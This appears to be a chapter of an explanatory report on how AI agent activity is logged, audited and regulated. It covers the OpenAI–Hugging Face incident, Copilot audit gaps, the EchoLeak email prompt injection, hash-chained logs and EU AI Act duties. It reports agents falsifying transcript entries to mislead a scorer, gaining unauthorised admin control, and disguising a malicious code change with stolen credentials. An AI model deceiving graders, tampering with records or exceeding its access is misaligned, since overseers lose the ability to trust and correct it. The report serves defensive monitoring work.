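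An earlier alert might have ended the same way as the one on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule addresses the decision about how to respond to an alert, which better detection alone would not do.

### Gaps and false entries in the surviving logs

The investigators had an unusually large amount of evidence, but each record had gaps.

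| Record | What survived | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox log, recovered by Hugging Face | 17,613 actions | Actions that took place elsewhere |
| Messages stored on OpenAI's package server | More than 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent by other routes, and possible changes before OpenAI copied the data on 20 July |
| Agents' transcripts, including reasoning | About 1,300 | Missing activity in most transcripts, no times for individual actions, and false entries in about 7% |

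To estimate how complete the transcripts were, METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the server and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' working environments reset, and some transcripts seem to have ended early.

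This is a practical way to find missing entries, because the server kept the messages separately from the transcripts. But actions an agent took without writing to the board could not appear in the sample, so the 90% figure does not apply to the agents' actions in general.

OpenAI also told METR that limits on time and computing power prevented it from supplying a timestamp for each action. METR reconstructed approximate timestamps and checked its method against 20 exact ones. The order of events in METR's account is therefore partly an estimate, even though the transcripts came from OpenAI, which ran the agents.

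The false entries are more worrying than the missing ones. Agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different command ran. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such entries in at least 96 transcripts. All the entries it found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no case where an agent used the technique to hide a large operation. It could not rule out subtler cases, and its automatic search missed at least one agent that had falsified entries.

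OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. However, METR found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had given it. OpenAI may have been referring to another copy of the logs, or the two groups may have examined different attempts. Neither report resolves the difference. METR's finding still shows that an agent's transcript can contain a false entry even when nobody edits it afterwards.

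The transcripts showed the steps the agents took to set up a false entry, and the agents often discussed the deception openly in their reasoning. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to mislead the automatic scorer rather than human investigators. An agent trying to deceive people might leave fewer signs.

The message store has a similar problem. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of systems connected to it, and OpenAI did not copy the data until the next day. METR considers it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, since it saw no successful edits and little reason for them to try. METR would not have needed to make that judgement if a copy had been stored where the agents could not reach it.

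### Reading the records of 1,200 agents

Nobody could have read all this material in the time available, so METR used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts. This took roughly $400,000 in free API credits. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the agents' analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

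METR found mistakes in the analysis agents' work. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and METR did not realise this for some time. Another summarised an attack in which an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent had both the description and the attacker's actions, but its summary did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive.

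METR then asked a second analysis agent to review the case. The second agent suggested that the first might have overstated the danger, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. But those agents had no authority over Hugging Face's code. A monitor that reads approvals therefore has to check whether the approvers had the authority to give them.

### The AI Security Institute and Medicare cases

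In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident during test runs. Unusual network traffic reportedly led to its discovery. METR mentions that agents from other companies had also set up unauthorised message boards, and refers to the institute's incident report. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said the institute's incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

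Network records are well suited to detecting this kind of failure because data leaving a system usually has to cross a network. In the cases so far, nearly all the alarms came from network traffic or other security records outside the agents. But if an agent is allowed to use an outside address, its traffic might look normal, as the email in the supplier case would have on the company's mail server.

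The case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how hard it can be to measure delay. A Medicare portal was accessed on 18 June 2026, and notification followed on 10 September, 84 days later. That interval could include the time before anyone noticed, the time spent investigating, and the time spent deciding whom to tell. Better monitoring would shorten the first and perhaps the second. If most of the 84 days were spent deciding whom to tell, monitoring would have made little difference.

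In the Hugging Face case, the dates of the leak, the disclosure and the attribution are all public, so readers can separate these delays. To judge how well the logs worked, readers of an incident report need the date of the first alert and the record that produced it, as well as the dates of the event and the notification.

### Entries missing from Microsoft's logs

Audit logs sometimes miss what a system did. Until August 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could read a file and use it in an answer without creating an entry for that access in the audit log. The security researcher Zack Korman reported the flaw. Microsoft fixed it but did not notify customers.

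The log could not have triggered an alarm, because the sign of the problem was a missing entry. To notice it, someone had to know that Copilot had read a file and then look for the entry. A company can do the same by asking Copilot about a test file and then checking the log. It needs to repeat the test with different kinds of requests, because a log can record most accesses correctly and still miss one kind.

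The flaw affects what a company can conclude from old logs. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that an employee used Copilot to read a confidential plan. They search the log and find nothing. If the log records every access, the chance falls to zero. If it records only 70% of accesses, the chance falls to about 3%:

(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 0.03

That calculation assumes that the log misses accesses at random. An employee who knew about the flaw could have used it to keep any improper access out of the log, and the empty log would then leave the chance at 10%. These percentages are invented, but they show why it matters that customers were not told about the flaw. Without a notice, investigators would have no reason to doubt an empty search result from before the fix.

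The file store's records might fill the gap, but only if Copilot's access created an entry there. Copilot may answer from a prebuilt index of documents, so investigators cannot assume that reading a passage leaves the same trace as opening a file.

Another gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, which did not log some administrative events. These events are changes to an agent's setup, such as who can use it, how users sign in or which sources it can reach. Without these entries, a company could have a record of every tool call an agent made and still be unable to find out who had given it access to the payroll files. The calls might all look permitted because someone had changed the permissions just before them and changed them back afterwards.

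A complete trace of each run would not fix this, because the change happens between runs. Investigators need a separate history of the agent's settings, or at least a copy of the settings that applied to each run. They could then compare two runs and see that the agent's access had changed, even if they could not tell who changed it.

### Data leaving through the reply

In the cases so far, the evidence was mostly outside the agent's replies. But with one flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the reply itself could leak data. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, a public list of security flaws. The company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025 under the name EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it and stated that it had affected no customers, so this is a weakness that researchers demonstrated rather than a known theft.

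The attack was a prompt injection by email. An outsider sent a message containing instructions for Copilot, and the recipient did not have to click on anything. If the recipient later asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved that email, Copilot could follow the instructions and put internal data into a web address in its reply. The recipient's software would load the address automatically, sending the data to the attacker.

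A log of Copilot's tool calls might contain nothing suspicious. Copilot would have searched the user's files and email, as intended, and then written a reply. The recipient's own software made the request to the outside address, so Copilot would not have called a tool to send anything, and a gate on tool calls would have had no forbidden call to block.

An output monitor could have stopped the leak if it had read the full reply, including any web addresses that the user would not see on the screen, and blocked it before the software displayed it. Displaying the reply sent the data, so a monitor that sampled replies an hour later could have detected the leak but not prevented it.

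Such a monitor could remove any outside address that the user's software would load automatically, without needing to recognise the confidential data. This is much easier than judging whether a sentence reveals a secret, such as the advice about the Leeds office. A fixed rule can work on the text here because the danger lies in a specific feature of the reply.

After an alarm, the company would still need the retrieval trace to find the outsider's email and remove it before another search retrieved it. A network record might show whether the recipient's software had contacted the address.

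### Failures that never become case reports

Case reports establish that a kind of failure can happen and often explain how people found it. They cannot show how common the failure is, because they lack a denominator. Nobody knows how many runs with tools took place in July 2026, or how many went wrong unnoticed.

According to METR's investigation, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs. About 1,200 of them used the message board, which is at most about 6%. But this rate depends heavily on the test. No model had solved 198 of OpenAI's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the task when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. The 6% figure therefore can't be used to predict how an office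 assistant would behave.

The published cases also over-represent failures that existing records can reveal. Suppose 100 agents send data to unusual addresses and another 100 give subtly wrong advice because of a planted document. If network monitoring detects 80 of the first group and users notice five of the second, 80 of the 85 known cases (94%) will come from the first group, although the two kinds of failure were equally common.

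The same bias affects comparisons between monitors. Environment records raised most of the alarms in this section, which is good evidence that they are useful but weaker evidence that they are better than output monitors or retrieval checks. For example, an answer that gives a false retention period for payroll records produces no unusual traffic and may never be investigated. Reports also tend to come from organisations that kept enough evidence to write them. A company without a tool-call log may have had the same kind of incident but been unable to describe it, or unaware of it.

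Wider access to records could reduce this problem. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to search a model's training data, partly to learn how often similar incidents occurred during training. OpenAI has done a version of this itself with automated reviews of millions of past runs. It found that sharing of unintended data between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs for the main model in the attack. Such a search can find failures that raised no alarm at the time, but only if the transcripts still exist and contain some sign of them.

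## How logs are built, protected and required by law

Investigators can search past runs only if those runs were logged, nobody has tampered with the logs, and the operator has not deleted them.

### Where to put the recorder

An operator can record an agent's work in four places.

| Position | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own code | Prompts, retrieved passages, written reasoning, and calls made through the code it covers | Actions by separate programs that the agent starts |
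| Gateway between agent and tools | Exact arguments and results of every call that passes through it | Calls that take another route, and which passages were in the prompt |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made on that machine | The reason for an action, and anything on other machines |
| Target system | The change itself, whichever route the agent took | The reason for the change, and sometimes whether a person or an agent made it |

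In the supplier case, a recorder in the agent's code could capture the letter, and a gateway could capture the outside address. If the agent had instead written a script that uploaded the spreadsheet to a website, the gateway and the mail server would have no entry for the upload. The operating system would record a new program opening the spreadsheet and connecting to an outside address.

AgentTrace, released in February 2026, is an example of a recorder in the agent's code. It is a Python package that adds logging while the agent runs, so developers don't have to rewrite the agent. AlSayyad and colleagues describe how it replaces each of the agent's public methods (named pieces of code that other code can call) with a wrapper:

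1. When something calls the method, the wrapper writes a "start" entry with the method's name, a summary of its arguments and the run's ID.
2. The wrapper runs the original method.
3. If the result contains a marked section of reasoning, the wrapper removes that section and logs it separately.
4. The wrapper writes a "complete" entry with the duration and a summary of the result, then returns the result to the agent. If the method failed, it writes an "error" entry and passes on the error.

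The "start" entry comes before the action, so a crash halfway through leaves an entry with no ending, which an investigator can use to see where to look.

AgentTrace also modifies common Python libraries for web requests, databases and temporary storage so that they record their activity. For a database query, the record includes the number of rows returned. That count could have exposed the false revenue total in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, if the data had come from a database and the missing rows had been lost after the query.

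AgentTrace has several weaknesses as a security record. Its summaries of arguments can leave out important details, such as an email address. It has no separate record of approvals. It only adds to its log files, but anyone with access to those files could edit them. The modified libraries cover only programs that use them, so AgentTrace would probably record that the agent started the upload script but not what the script sent. An agent that can change its own code might also remove the wrappers. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the extra load as low but report no measurements.

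AlSayyad and colleagues contrast AgentTrace with AgentSight, which links a model's prompts to events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program can't avoid the kernel by using a different library. They correctly object that such records contain little about the agent's intentions, but AgentTrace captures only what the model wrote about its intentions, which may be wrong.

Operators therefore need at least one recorder that the agent cannot alter and one that captures the prompt. The false transcript entries in the Hugging Face case show why a recorder that the agent can alter is not enough.

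### OpenTelemetry's changing format

Logs from several recorders are easier to combine if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the main attempt to standardize these names. Their basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation with an ID that links it to related operations.

Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes in five successive versions. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, and 1.40 added a span for retrieval. The project also stopped using a separate event for each message, which had made long conversations hard to search.

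In May 2026, the conventions still had the status "Development", meaning they could change. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, this was still true after the project moved them to their own repository. The conventions now also cover an agent's planning.

Renamed log fields can make an investigator miss evidence. Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry semantic conventions replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". An investigator who searched a year of logs for only the new name would find nothing from before the change, and might conclude that the company had not used a given provider. Operators should store the version number with each log and translate old names before searching.

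### How a hash chain works

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one character gives a different hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on its own content and on the hash before it:

hₖ = H(eₖ, hₖ₋₁)

Here eₖ is the content of entry k, hₖ is its hash, and H is the hash function. A log of the supplier case might contain these three entries, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones.

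| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search returned the supplier's letter | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | Officer allowed the email | 7a1c | 52e9 |
| 3 | Email tool sent the spreadsheet to an outside address | 52e9 | c40b |

If someone changes entry 2 to "Officer refused the email", its hash becomes 9d37. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, 52e9, so a check of the chain fails.

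However, anyone who controls the file can rebuild the chain. They could delete entry 2, put 7a1c in the next entry as its previous hash, and recalculate that entry's own hash as e815. The new file has two entries and passes every check. The file would be the same if the software had never recorded the approval, so nobody could tell from the file alone which had happened. Removing the last entry is even easier, since no later hash depends on it.

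### What an outside witness adds

*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package that writes a hash-chained log of an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. Its developer, Brian Kuan, proposes that a witness outside the operator's control regularly store the number of entries and the latest hash.

If the witness stored "3 entries, c40b" before the deletion, the rebuilt file would not match, because it has two entries and ends in e815. If someone had instead reworded entry 2 and rebuilt the chain, only the hash would differ.

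| Problem | Chain alone | Chain and witness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 2 and leaves the rest | Detected | Detected |
| Someone deletes entry 2 and rebuilds the chain | Missed | Detected |
| Someone removes entry 3 | Missed | Detected |
| The software never writes entry 2 | Missed | Missed |
| The software writes a false entry 2 | Missed | Missed |

A chain cannot prove that every record was written. A witness, which Zorz presents as the answer, solves only part of this problem because it can expose a later deletion but not a record that was never written. To detect that omission, an investigator needs another source, such as the mail server.

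The witness also protects only the entries that existed when it last stored the numbers. If it stores them every hour, an operator has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries. The witness has to keep the old numbers, because otherwise an operator could rebuild the chain, submit the new hash and erase the evidence of the change. With the old numbers, a checker can take a log that now has 500 entries, recalculate the hash at entry 3 and compare it with the stored hash, c40b.

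A witness run by the operator may satisfy the operator's own staff, but it gives a customer little reason to trust the log. This argument is sound, although Kuan has an interest in it because he plans to fund his work by selling an independent witness service. He says most current users are engineers and security researchers trying out the package.

### What logs cost to keep and read

Text logs take up little space. Suppose a run starts with a 20-kilobyte prompt and makes four tool calls that each return 10 kilobytes. The prompt for each of the model's five responses includes all the earlier text, so logging every full prompt takes 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 + 60 = 200 kilobytes. Storing each piece once and referring back to it takes 60 kilobytes. For 100,000 such runs, the totals are 20 gigabytes and 6 gigabytes, both cheap to store. Screenshots, or transcripts that run to millions of tokens, would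 need far more space.

Reading the logs is a bigger burden. Zorz calculates that reading the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face log at one per minute would take 12 days without a break. At eight hours a day, it would take more than seven working weeks. Language models can do most of this reading, but people then have to check the models' work.

Logs also create security risks. AgentTrace records the headers of web requests, which often contain access tokens, so someone who stole the log might be able to use the tokens to get into other systems. A log of complete prompts would bring together personal data from many sources, and staff who could not open the original files might be able to read that data in the log.

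A log can also preserve an attack. A full record of the supplier case includes the instruction hidden in white text in the letter. If a security analyst later asks an assistant with an email tool to summarise that record, the instruction could take effect again. The model that reads the logs should therefore have no tools that can send or change anything.

### Full text, redacted text and hashes

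Operators can reduce these risks by redacting sensitive values or storing only hashes of the content. Halo-record keeps a hash of each argument and a summary, which it redacts by searching for common formats of secrets and personal data. This search could find a card number but would probably miss a sentence about closing the Leeds office, because such a sentence has no special format.

The next table shows what an investigator could still find if tool names, times, identities, access rights and document IDs remain readable. Its entries follow from the definitions of the failures, not from an experiment. "Yes" means the log contains the evidence, not that anyone will notice it.

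| Failure | Full text | Redacted text | Hashes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | Yes | Yes, unless the harm is in the removed part | Only with a copy of the reply from elsewhere |
| Forbidden call | Yes | Yes, unless the rule depends on a removed value | Yes, if the tool itself is forbidden or there is a list of permitted values to compare |
| Wrongful access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoned source | Yes | Usually, though an address in the instruction may be missing | Only if an unaltered copy of the source survives |
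| Misreported result | Yes | Yes, unless the misreported value is missing | Rarely, because a paraphrase has a different hash from the original |
| Harmful sequence of permitted steps | Yes | Usually | Sometimes, because the same file has the same hash at each step |
| Uninformed approval | Yes, if the log includes the screen | Not if redaction hides whether the address was on the screen | No, though hashes can show that the agent ran a different action from the one approved |
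| Missing record | Only by comparison with another record | Only by comparison with another record | Only by comparison with another record |

Investigators can still find forbidden calls when a log contains hashes instead of the original values. If a company may email only 30 approved addresses, an investigator can hash all 30 and look for calls whose hash matches none of them. This would reveal the email in the supplier case but not who received it. Redacted logs can also reveal such calls if the software replaces each address with a label such as "outside the company".

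Hashes do not always hide the original value. A US social security number has nine digits, so a computer can hash all one billion possibilities and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the value before hashing prevents this, as long as the random number stays secret. But if the software uses a different random number each time, equal values get different hashes. An investigator who doesn't have the random numbers then can't use the hashes to follow a file from step to step.

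### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires logs only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and some products subject to safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary office assistant would usually not be high-risk, so the Act would not require the company in the supplier case to keep any of the five records.

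The European Commission's *Article 12* contains the basic rule. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. (A provider develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses it.)

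Article 19, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers and requires them to monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

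None of the three articles requires retrieval traces, tool-call logs or approval records by name. The closest requirement is that systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must log at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Those fields cover part of a retrieval trace and part of an approval record, but the articles list no minimum fields for other high-risk systems.

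The general wording may still require more than a log of replies. If an AI recruitment agent searches applicants' files and emails rejections, its provider would find it hard to argue that those searches and emails are irrelevant to identifying risks. This is an interpretation, and the Commission has yet to issue guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26. Neither article requires logs to be tamper-evident.

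Both retention duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If a provider has the tool-call log, a deployer has the approvals and another company runs the email tool, no single organisation has to keep or combine all three sets of records. Article 25 may help, because it requires a provider to agree in writing with its suppliers, including tool suppliers, on the information and access it needs to comply. Most free and open-source tools are exempt.

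### New dates after the 2026 Omnibus

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed Articles 12, 19 and 26, partly because the technical standards were late, but did not change the articles' wording.

| System | Date from which the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
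| High-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, so a company could keep selling an unchanged system without meeting the logging rules. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

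The Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements, including one on keeping logs, to the machinery law by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where existing product law offers at least equal protection.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to keep data and documents it considers necessary for checking compliance. This power applies mainly to systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and to systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. Such an order could preserve logs that a company would otherwise delete, but it can't recover logs that have already been deleted.

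### Limits from data protection law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), operators may log only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. The Omnibus confirms that the GDPR continues to apply, with exceptions for bias testing and for supervised trials of new systems. The AI Act's six-month minimum therefore does not apply where data protection law requires earlier deletion.

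Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, recommends logging only what the three purposes in Article 12 require, replacing names with codes where possible, and defining each field clearly so that reviewers can examine it in a privacy assessment. This is sensible, but an operator can't always predict which data an investigation will need. Before the leak in the supplier case, few people would have thought it necessary for security to log the full text of a supplier's letter.

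An operator could keep full text for 30 days and the remaining fields for six months, but some failures are discovered only after these records have been deleted. In the Medicare case, notification came 84 days after the access, when the full text would already have been gone. If someone planted a page in January and removed it in February, and nobody noticed the wrong answers until September, the remaining fields would be gone too.

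Deleting old data also conflicts with a hash chain, because removing an entry breaks the chain. An operator can avoid this by storing the full text and a random number outside the chain and putting only a hash of the two in it. When the retention period ends, the operator deletes both. The chain still passes its checks, and nobody can recover the text by guessing. Names and other personal data in the remaining fields would still need a deletion date.

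### Standards for AI logs

Two standards may eventually give providers a more specific list of what to record. One is ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC 24970), which covers common capabilities and requirements for recording events in AI systems. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* reported on 5 June 2026 that it had just reached the final-draft stage. ISO lists it as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production left, but StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* lists it as a final draft.

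The European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is at an earlier stage. Europe's standards bodies sent the draft to their members for comment in May. Smith explains that both documents are meant to support Article 12 of the AI Act. Under the Act, a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard can generally presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, so the final list of events could matter more in practice than the law's broad wording.

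TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, an article for heads of corporate security, recommends recording the data and tools a model accessed, its tool calls, handoffs between AI tools, human interventions, and changes to the model, including who made them. It also recommends recording how the model reached its decision. This is harder because the model's written reasoning may not be an accurate account.
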